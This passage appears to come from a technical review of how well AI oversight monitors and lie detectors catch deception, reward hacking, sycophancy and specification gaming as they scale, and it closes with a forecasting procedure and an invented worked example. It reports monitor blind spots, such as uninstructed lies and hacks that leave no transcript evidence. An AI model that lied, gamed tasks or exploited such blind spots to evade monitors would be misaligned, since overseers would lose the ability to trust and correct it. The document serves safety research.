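| Paired AUC on uninstructed lies, detector trained on the model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Paired AUC on uninstructed lies, detector trained on prewritten answers | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Uninstructed lies flagged at the working threshold | 9% | 2% |

The paired AUC is the probability that a lie scores higher than the truthful answer to the same question. Judging by the first row alone, the larger detector removed two thirds of the remaining error.

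Part of that improvement may come from a change in the mix of lies. Uninstructed lies made up 9% of the lies in the 8-billion-parameter test and only 4% in the other. If a detector had an AUC of 0.97 on instructed lies and 0.60 on uninstructed ones at both sizes, its overall AUC would still rise from 0.94 to 0.95, only because uninstructed lies became rarer. A developer can avoid this by keeping the proportion of each type of lie fixed when comparing sizes.

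The blind spot shrinks, persists or worsens depending on the measure and the detector. The share of uninstructed lies that the detector missed at its working threshold rose from 91% to 98%, which would count as worsening, but the two detectors did not necessarily have the same false alarm rate on these answers. At a 5% false alarm rate, the miss rate estimated from the paired AUCs and the normal model falls from about 89% to 79% for the detector trained on the model's own answers, and stays at about 94% for the detector trained on prewritten answers. These estimates are rough because a paired comparison removes differences between questions that affect performance at a real threshold.

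The safest reading is that the failure persists at larger scale. Under every measure, the 70-billion-parameter detector still misses most of these lies. The evidence for any change is weak because there are only two sizes and each model wrote its own lies, so the larger detector was tested on a different and perhaps subtler set. That set contained 122 lies, so flagging 2% means catching two or three.

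Hollinsworth and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that the detectors are broken. Many of the uninstructed lies mislead by omission or mild phrasing, and several disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. Some of the misses may therefore be answers a reasonable person would not call lies. A developer should have people recheck the missed cases before forecasting whether a larger monitor will close a gap like this, because misses caused by wrong labels will not disappear with scale.

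### Detectors moved to new data

The detectors worked well on answers like those they were trained on, but much less well on others. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some detectors on two other collections of true and false statements, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and tested them on DolusChat. They set each detector to catch 90% of the lies and measured its false alarm rate, the share of truthful answers it flagged. The table shows the rates they reported, and its last column gives the equivalent $d$ under the normal model.

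| Model family | Training data for the detector | False alarm rate | Approximate $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 4.0 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 3.1 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 | DolusChat | 1.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 | MASK | 43% to 67% | 0.8 to 1.5 |

Changing the training data lowered $d$ by 1.0 to 1.7 for the Llama detectors and by about 2 or more for the Qwen3 detectors. In the scores published by Cundy and Gleave, going from 1 to 70 billion parameters raised $d$ by only about 0.7. This comparison mixes two studies and relies on the normal model, but the difference is large. If a monitor fails because its training examples don't match the cases it has to judge, better examples will probably help more than a larger model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also advise developers to work on the detector's data before scaling up.

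The false alarm rates matter because someone has to review what the monitor flags. Out of 10,000 truthful answers, the Qwen3 detector trained on DolusChat would flag 190, and the ones trained on MASK would flag at least 4,300. A developer also needs labelled examples from the new task to find the threshold that catches 90% of lies there.

When the researchers trained a detector on the model's own answers and then applied it to prewritten ones, false alarms rose much more at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. When they trained it on prewritten answers and applied it to the model's own, even the smaller model's detector flagged more than half of truthful answers at high detection rates. When the training and test answers both came from the model itself, the larger detector kept its false alarm rate low up to a detection rate of about 90%. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but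 these results are a reason not to assume that a larger monitor will be more robust to new data.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also did not test monitors that read the text, which are the most common kind, or models that reason at length before answering. In DolusChat, the conversation always contains the information that exposes the lie, and they say that a monitor reading the text can easily spot these lies and would do better than a probe.

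### Prompted critics in 2023

Prompted monitors looked much less promising a few years ago. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked models to analyse an answer's flaws and then decide whether the answer was correct, which is close to what a monitor does. The test had about 1,000 answers in each of three categories, which were maths problems, programming problems and questions about popular misconceptions. They tested several model families, including Google's PaLM-2, which ranges in size from XXS to L.

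Every model of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing on all three tasks. PaLM-2-L, the largest, did clearly better on the maths problems and the misconceptions, but on code it got only 54.14% of verdicts right. A forecaster who had only the PaLM-2 models up to medium size would have seen no improvement on any task, although performance on two of them rose at the next size.

The result on code may not be above chance. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the score would be 2.6 standard errors above 50%. But the answers cover only the 164 HumanEval problems, about six per problem. If verdicts on the same problem are correlated at 0.3, as in the earlier example of grouped hacks, the standard error rises to 2.5 points and the difference from guessing is no longer significant.

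Luo and colleagues also made the test unusually hard, to distinguish strong models from weak ones. For each maths problem and misconception, they looked for the wrong answer that the models gave most often, and for each programming problem they chose wrong programs that passed most of the tests. They favoured questions that models answered correctly only some of the time. The scores therefore understate how well the models would have judged ordinary answers. A developer who collects only cases that are hard for the current monitor will get similarly pessimistic results.

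Luo and colleagues also had each PaLM-2 model judge its own answers. Larger models did this better on maths problems. On questions about misconceptions, every size stayed near chance, although PaLM-2-L beat chance when it judged the full set of answers. The researchers suggest that a wrong maths answer usually comes from a slip, which the model can notice when it checks its work, whereas a wrong answer about a misconception comes from a false belief that the model still has when it checks.

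This difference could help a developer sort blind spots by whether a larger monitor is likely to fix them. If an agent breaks a requirement because it lost track of it, a larger monitor from the same family may well catch the violation. If the agent and the monitor both treat the conduct as acceptable, making both larger may not help. But Luo and colleagues found that larger models were generally good at judging the answers of smaller ones, so whether a larger monitor helps also depends on how much larger it is than the model it monitors.

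Monitors have since become far better at judging code. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 54% accuracy corresponds to a $d$ of only about 0.2 under the normal model. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek monitors described at the beginning had a $d$ of about 2.2 on hacks in coding tasks. We can't attribute this improvement to size alone, because the newer models also differ in data and training. PaLM-2 was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The tasks differ too, since a hack can leave visible signs, such as an edited test file, while a program with a subtle bug may leave none. Still, a 2023 forecast that prompted models would keep failing to judge code would have been badly wrong.

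### Twenty-two monitors on the same cases

The next study is much closer to monitoring, but it offers few comparisons within a family. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 of them proprietary and 10 open. They used 3,010 cases in pairs, with one harmful and one harmless response to each request. The cases fall into three categories:

- **Safety and permission violations**, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request.
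- **Sycophancy and bias**, where a hint in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer.
- **Specification gaming**, where the model appears to succeed at a task by exploiting a loophole. Reward hacking belongs here.

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Open models generally missed more than proprietary ones, but that comparison does not show an effect of size, because the sizes of most proprietary models are unpublished. Yang and colleagues focused on models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so the results may understate what the strongest models could do.

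The monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Across the 22 models, the correlation between miss rate and false alarm rate was −0.54, with a 95% interval from about −0.78 to −0.15. The monitors gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so Yang and colleagues could not set them all to the same false alarm rate. Differences in threshold alone could therefore produce this correlation.

The correlation also explains only 29% of the variance. Some monitors did worse than others on both rates, so they really were worse at the task. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had some of the best combinations of the two rates.

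The clearest comparison of sizes is between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Both flagged a large share of harmless responses, more than most of the other monitors did. A nearly ninefold increase in size did not fix this problem, though a developer whose monitor gives scores could correct it by raising the threshold. The two versions would have to be compared at equal false alarm rates to determine whether the larger one is better.

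The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering had a much lower miss rate than the version of the same size that answers directly. A developer who compared a small monitor that answers directly with a large one that reasons could easily attribute the whole improvement to size. But DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-V3.1 had similar miss rates, so reasoning does not always make such a difference.

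The prompt also affected monitors' errors. When Yang and colleagues asked monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised far more false alarms. The same request helped little with sycophancy, where monitors missed many cases and raised few false alarms. The researchers think this is because a safety violation is often a passage the monitor can quote, whereas a hint's influence is spread over the whole response. A larger monitor might help more when the evidence is spread out, but the study doesn't include a series of monitor sizes to test this.

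### Fine-tuning repaired one category and not another

Yang and colleagues also tried the main alternative to waiting for a larger monitor: training the current one on its failures. They assembled 153,581 examples and fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers directly. Before training, it missed 59% of the safety violations in code. After training on that kind of violation, it missed almost none of the test cases and flagged only 3% of harmless ones. Because it flagged so few harmless cases, a looser threshold cannot explain the improvement.

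The same training made the monitor worse at detecting specification gaming in code, raising its miss rate from the original model's 49% to 86%. Training on the full set of examples raised it less, to 70%. A developer who checked only the category used in training would have replaced the original model without noticing that the new one misses most specification gaming.

Part of the rise to 70% may come from a higher threshold, since training on the full set also lowered false alarms overall. For a monitor with a $d$ of 1, raising the threshold enough to cut the false alarm rate from 16% to 6% also raises the miss rate from 49% to 70%. The developer could undo such a shift by lowering the threshold for this category, but would need different training examples if the monitor's $d$ also fell.

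After training on sycophancy, the monitor missed few cases of almost any kind, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses, which would make it useless in practice. The miss rate alone would have made this look like the most general improvement in the study.

Because the researchers fine-tuned only one size of monitor, the experiment does not show whether a larger one would have applied what it learned to specification gaming. A developer could test this with fairly little compute by fine-tuning small monitors of several sizes on one category and measuring how their $d$ changes on the others. If $d$ drops less on the untrained categories as the monitors get larger, that would be a reason to combine retraining with a larger model.

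### The direction of each failure

The table lists failures with results for at least two monitor sizes from the same model family. Confidence refers only to the direction of change within the sizes tested. It is lower where only two sizes were tested, false alarm rates differed, or the monitored model changed along with the monitor.

| Failure | Family | Sizes | Direction with size | Confidence |
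|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected deception, detector catching at least 80% of lies in training | Llama 3 | 1 to 405 billion | Shrinks | High for the whole system, low for the detector alone |
| Undetected deception, detector catching at least 90% of lies in training | Qwen3 | 0.6 to 32 billion | Shrinks | Moderate |
| Detector errors on familiar kinds of lies | Llama 3 | 1 to 70 billion | Shrinks, but slowly after 8 billion | Moderate |
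| Missing uninstructed lies | Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | Persists | Moderate |
| False alarms on prewritten answers after training on the model's own | Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | Worsens | Low |
| Misjudging answers to maths problems | PaLM-2 | XXS to L | Persists up to medium size, then shrinks | Moderate |
| Misjudging programs | PaLM-2 | XXS to L | Persists | Moderate for PaLM-2, low for newer families |
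| Overlooking its own misconceptions | PaLM-2 | XXS to L | Persists | Moderate |
| Flagging harmless responses when prompted for a verdict | Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | Persists | Low |

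## Forecasts made before the larger model was trained

Researchers learned the directions in that table only after building the larger monitors. A developer who has to decide earlier needs to know how often forecasts from smaller models come true. The best evidence comes from forecasts recorded before anyone knew the result, because in a back-test researchers can choose the curve and the tasks after seeing the answer. The recorded forecasts concern coding problems and exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about monitors.

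How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. The extrapolation factor measures this as the target model's training compute divided by the largest training compute of any model in the fit.

### GPT-4's coding score

Before training finished, OpenAI registered a forecast of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems mentioned earlier. The forecast used only information from before training began. The models in the fit had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the extrapolation factor was at least 1,000.

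A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and fitted a power law in training compute $C$:

$$-\text{mean}\big(\log(\text{pass rate})\big) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

If $k$ were 0.2, multiplying the compute by 1,000 would cut the left side to a quarter. A fall from 2 to 0.5, for example, means that the geometric mean of the pass rates rises from 14% to 61%. The geometric mean can differ a lot from the ordinary average. For pass rates of 90% and 10%, the geometric mean is 30%, while the ordinary average is 50%.

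OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. It reports that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The 15 missing problems most resemble a blind spot. The method needs problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and very low rates are hard to measure. The forecast is therefore good evidence that a skill can be predicted from much smaller models if they already have some of it, but it is not evidence about skills they lack. OpenAI named Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

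OpenAI also accurately forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code, using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any results from the run.

### Llama 3 and one science test

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, the set of science questions mentioned earlier. The first step predicts the model's loss on the correct answers from training compute, and the second converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. The forecast was slightly too low.

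Meta extrapolated much further in the first step, from compute to loss, than in the second, from loss to accuracy, which is usually less reliable. The first step used models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations, and the target took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, 3,800 times as many. The second also used the older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had about a fiftieth of the target's compute. These models had different training data and a different tokenizer, so adding them could have distorted the curve, but it apparently did little harm.

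Meta says the method allows a forecast before training begins but does not say it recorded one, so the result counts as a back-test. The result also covers only one benchmark, on which accuracy was easy to predict. After fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 94.8% and the largest model scored 96.9%. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, even a fairly large error in the predicted loss hardly changes the predicted accuracy.

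### A ladder of small models

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 16 small models to predict the accuracy of two larger models from the same family, OLMo 2, on eight tasks, and it reports its failures. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four different amounts of data. The extrapolation factor was about 80 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 200 for the 13-billion-parameter one. The paper does not say that the forecasts were registered, so this is also a back-test.

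Like Meta, they went by way of the loss on the correct answers. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Task | Error at 7 billion | Error at 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

With the 5-point margin used for monitors, the forecasts would have been accurate enough on five of the eight tasks at both sizes. On the two ARC tests, they underestimated performance. Meta had forecast ARC Challenge accurately with a much larger extrapolation factor, so one accurate forecast on a benchmark is weak evidence that the next one will be accurate.

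Bhagia and colleagues later used the same small models to predict the performance of a 32-billion-parameter model, with an extrapolation factor of about 590. The prediction errors grew overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

They had not included BoolQ and WinoGrande among the eight tasks because the results were too noisy. They still calculated forecasts for both at 7 billion parameters, and the BoolQ forecast was off by only 1.8% of the true accuracy. But the predicted loss was off by 11.4%, and the second step was off by 4.3% even when given the true loss. The two errors presumably cancelled out, and a forecaster can't rely on that happening again.

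The accuracy of the forecasts also depended on the choice of loss. When the researchers used the loss on general web text instead, the errors on ARC Challenge fell to 0.9 and 2.5 points, but those on MMLU and HellaSwag grew. Schaeffer and colleagues had traced much of the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the wrong options, so the researchers also tried a loss that takes those options into account. It improved four of the eight forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model and worsened the other four, including the one for MMLU, whose error rose from 0.6 to 9.0 points.

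To tell in advance which forecasts will fail, Bhagia and colleagues suggest measuring how much a small model's loss on a task fluctuates over the last ten saved copies of its training run. Across ten tasks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step. Most of that correlation comes from WinoGrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33. The check takes little effort, but a small fluctuation is only weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

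The answer format may be the most important limitation of these forecasts for monitors. All of them compare the losses on the full text of each option. When small models have to choose a letter instead, they only guess. Forecasting MMLU accuracy in that format required saved copies of the target models themselves, from up to halfway through training for the 7-billion-parameter model and a quarter of the way for the 13-billion-parameter one. A monitor that answers "hack" or "legitimate" chooses a label in much the same way.

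### Fine-tuning to bring a missing skill forward

If every small monitor is near chance, the previous methods have no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got a signal from such models by fine-tuning them on examples of the task. The skill then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more examples made it appear in even weaker ones.

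They describe performance with a line that is flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, and rises from there:

$$\text{Performance} = A \max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

$B$ is the level of guessing and $A$ the slope after the threshold. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

The forecaster estimates the constants from fine-tuned models and then lowers $D$ to nearly zero. In practice, the researchers lower it only to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

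Suppose a monitor starts to recognise a class of hacks at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, and at 1.98 after fine-tuning on 1,000. If $\alpha$ is 1, each tenfold reduction in examples lowers this threshold by 0.12, so with ten examples in the prompt the monitor would need a loss of 1.74. A planned monitor with an expected loss of 1.80 would still miss these hacks, while one with an expected loss of 1.70 would begin to catch them. With a different $\alpha$, the drop per tenfold reduction would not be constant, and the predicted threshold would change.

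Snell and colleagues tested the method on the openly available OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the curve to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. It predicted successfully up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K (maths word problems), 2.3 times on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical), and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. If training data grows in proportion to model size, quadrupling compute only doubles model size.

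The researchers also counted a forecast as successful if its threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. This is less strict than it sounds, because on the curve they used to convert Llama 2's loss into model size, 0.1 corresponds to almost a threefold difference in size. They used that curve in a separate forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version, which they translated into roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because no Llama 2 model of that size exists.

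The method predicts when improvement begins but was not designed to predict how large the improvement will be. Applying it to a small monitor may also remove the need for a larger one, if fine-tuning on a few hundred examples makes the small monitor catch the hacks.

### Many model families on shared axes

A model family usually contains only three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a steep rise. Hundreds of public models exist, but plotting them all against training compute does not work well, because some families perform much better than others with the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses measured capability instead of compute to fit many families together.

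They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first is roughly general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Each model's position on these three axes is a vector $S$, and the method assumes that

$$\log\frac{E}{1-E} = \beta^{\top} S + b, \qquad S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

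Here $E$ is the error rate on the task being forecast. The constants $\beta$ and $b$ are the same for all families, while $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how capability depends on compute $C$ within family $f$. Combining families is therefore valid only if two models with the same benchmark profile do equally well on the task being forecast, whoever trained them.

Ruan and colleagues predicted where performance would rise on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, using models that mostly scored close to guessing. They usually fitted their curves to models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which left 47 models to fit and 30 to test. They registered the fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, and the forecasts held up. The newer models included the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was trained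 with about 450 times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The registered check tests only the first of the two equations, which predicts a new model's score on a hard task from its scores on easier benchmarks. Those scores can't be measured before the model is trained, so a developer forecasting from planned size also needs the second equation, fitted to the few models of one family. Ruan and colleagues found that this second relation was close to a straight line within families, but the registered check does not show how large the combined error of the two equations would be.

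Using capability scores seems better than transferring a curve based on loss. In the 2026 comparison by Hu and colleagues, which used completed training runs, logistic curves had about four times as much error on models from other families as on new seeds of the models they were fitted to.

A developer could run a dozen public models as monitors on the same hacks and plot their $d$ against these axes. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. The forecast could be wrong if a blind spot depends on something the benchmarks do not measure, such as how readily a model accepts the user's judgement.

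### A procedure for monitors

The following procedure is a synthesis of the methods discussed so far. None of the studies tested it as a whole.

1. **Fix the test.** Choose the hacks, the harmless transcripts, the prompt and the reasoning budget, and set a separate threshold for each monitor so that all have the same false alarm rate.
2. **Record a continuous score.** Measure $d$ or the AUC beside the miss rate.
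3. **Split the misses by type.** Define a few types by their likely cause before looking at how they change with size.
4. **Repeat the small runs.** Train several monitors at each small size with different seeds, and tune the training settings for each size.
5. **Hold out the largest existing monitor.** Fit the curves to the others and see how far off they are.
6. **Compare rival curves.** Include at least one that levels off, and keep the spread between their forecasts as part of the uncertainty.
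7. **Register three probabilities.** Write down the chances that the gap will shrink, persist or worsen, together with the planned size and data, the margin and the test, before training starts.

If the small monitors have a $d$ near zero, the fine-tuning method or the shared axes can replace the ordinary curves in steps 5 and 6. Any leftover compute is probably best used to train another small monitor that is larger than the rest. Bhagia and colleagues found that adding larger models to their ladder of small models reduced the errors more than training the existing ones for longer.

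The continuous score can also reduce the number of monitors needed to estimate how hard each hack is. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, probabilities gave reliable estimates of difficulty from as few as two models, while right-or-wrong answers required 30 to 60 times as many. But the simulated probabilities had very little noise, so estimates from real monitors would probably require more of them.

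The steps differ in how much testing they have had:

| Step | On monitors | On capability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the test | Used, but real false alarm rates drifted from the 5% target | Fixed questions and prompts are standard; most have no false alarm rate |
| Continuous score | One back-test, on lie detectors | Tested often, with mixed results |
| Split by type | Used to measure failures, not to forecast them | Tested in back-tests |
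| Repeat small runs | Used in part; the largest lie detector model had one run | Tested, mostly on small models |
| Hold out the largest | One back-test, on lie detectors | Tested often |
| Rival curves | One back-test, where all three were too optimistic | Tested often |
| Register probabilities | Not tested | Registered forecasts exist, but not for these three outcomes |

### A worked forecast

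In the earlier example, the largest existing monitor misses 400 of 1,000 accepted hacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose it has 8 billion parameters and the developer plans one with 32 billion. With the same 5-point margin, the gap counts as shrinking if the larger monitor misses less than 35% of the hacks and as worsening if it misses more than 45%. All these numbers are invented.

The developer sorts the hacks into 800 that leave evidence in the transcript and 200 that leave almost none.

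| Size | Missed, with evidence | Missed, without evidence | Miss rate | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 510 | 180 | 69% | 1.15 |
| 2 billion | 400 | 180 | 58% | 1.44 |
| 4 billion | 300 | 180 | 48% | 1.70 |
| 8 billion | 220 | 180 | 40% | 1.90 |

First the developer holds out the 8-billion-parameter monitor. A straight line fitted to the $d$ values of the other three monitors predicts a miss rate of 37%, and a curve whose gains shrink with each doubling predicts just under 40%. The curve's prediction is closer to the actual rate, but the curve has enough constants to pass exactly through any three such points.

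The straight line fitted to all four monitors predicts 22% for the planned size, and the flattening curve predicts 29%. If the developer fits only the hacks with evidence and assumes the monitor will keep missing 180 of the others, the forecasts are 26% and 29%. The developer settles on 29%.

Repeated runs at the small sizes suggest a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. The developer allows another 6 points for the choice of curve, since the rival forecasts differ by up to 7 points and the straight line was already off by 3 after a single doubling. Combined as independent errors, these come to about 8 points. Sampling error with 1,000 hacks is only 1.4 points, which adds almost nothing to the total.

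The first row of the next table comes from a normal distribution around 29% with that spread, and assumes that the trend continues. The developer puts the chance that the trend breaks at 15%, to cover a reversal or an unplanned change in training, and thinks that if it breaks, a better result is the least likely of the three outcomes.

| | Shrinks | Persists | Worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the trend continues (85%) | 77.3% | 20.4% | 2.3% |
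| If the trend breaks (15%) | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Registered forecast | 69% | 23% | 8% |

The second row and the 15% chance of a break are judgements, and the forecast depends on them. If the chance of a break were 30%, the probability that the gap shrinks would fall to 60%.

The developer should start giving the monitor records from the host machine rather than wait for the larger monitor. The gap will probably shrink with scale, but the hacks without evidence would keep the miss rate at 18% even if the monitor caught everything else, so the chance of reaching the 10% target is close to zero.

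### Scoring the forecast

Once the larger monitor exists, the developer can score the three probabilities with the Brier rule, which adds up their squared differences from 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the other two. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. If the new monitor misses 31% of the hacks, the gap has shrunk, and the score is $(1 - 0.69)^2 + 0.23^2 + 0.08^2$, or about 0.16.

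The table compares this forecast with a bolder one and with giving each outcome a third.

| Forecast | Score if it shrinks | If it persists | If it worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69%, 23%, 8% | 0.16 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| 95%, 4%, 1% | 0.00 | 1.82 | 1.88 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The bold forecast does better this time. But if the true chances are 69%, 23% and 8%, it will average 0.57 over many such cases, which is worse than the 0.46 for a forecast that states those chances. Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by writing down what they believe.

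The developer can't distinguish skill from luck with a single score, so they need many forecasts. They can make several for each new monitor, one for every class of hacks, but these forecasts concern the same training run and will tend to be right or wrong together. Ten forecasts about one monitor are therefore weaker evidence about the method than ten spread over several monitors.
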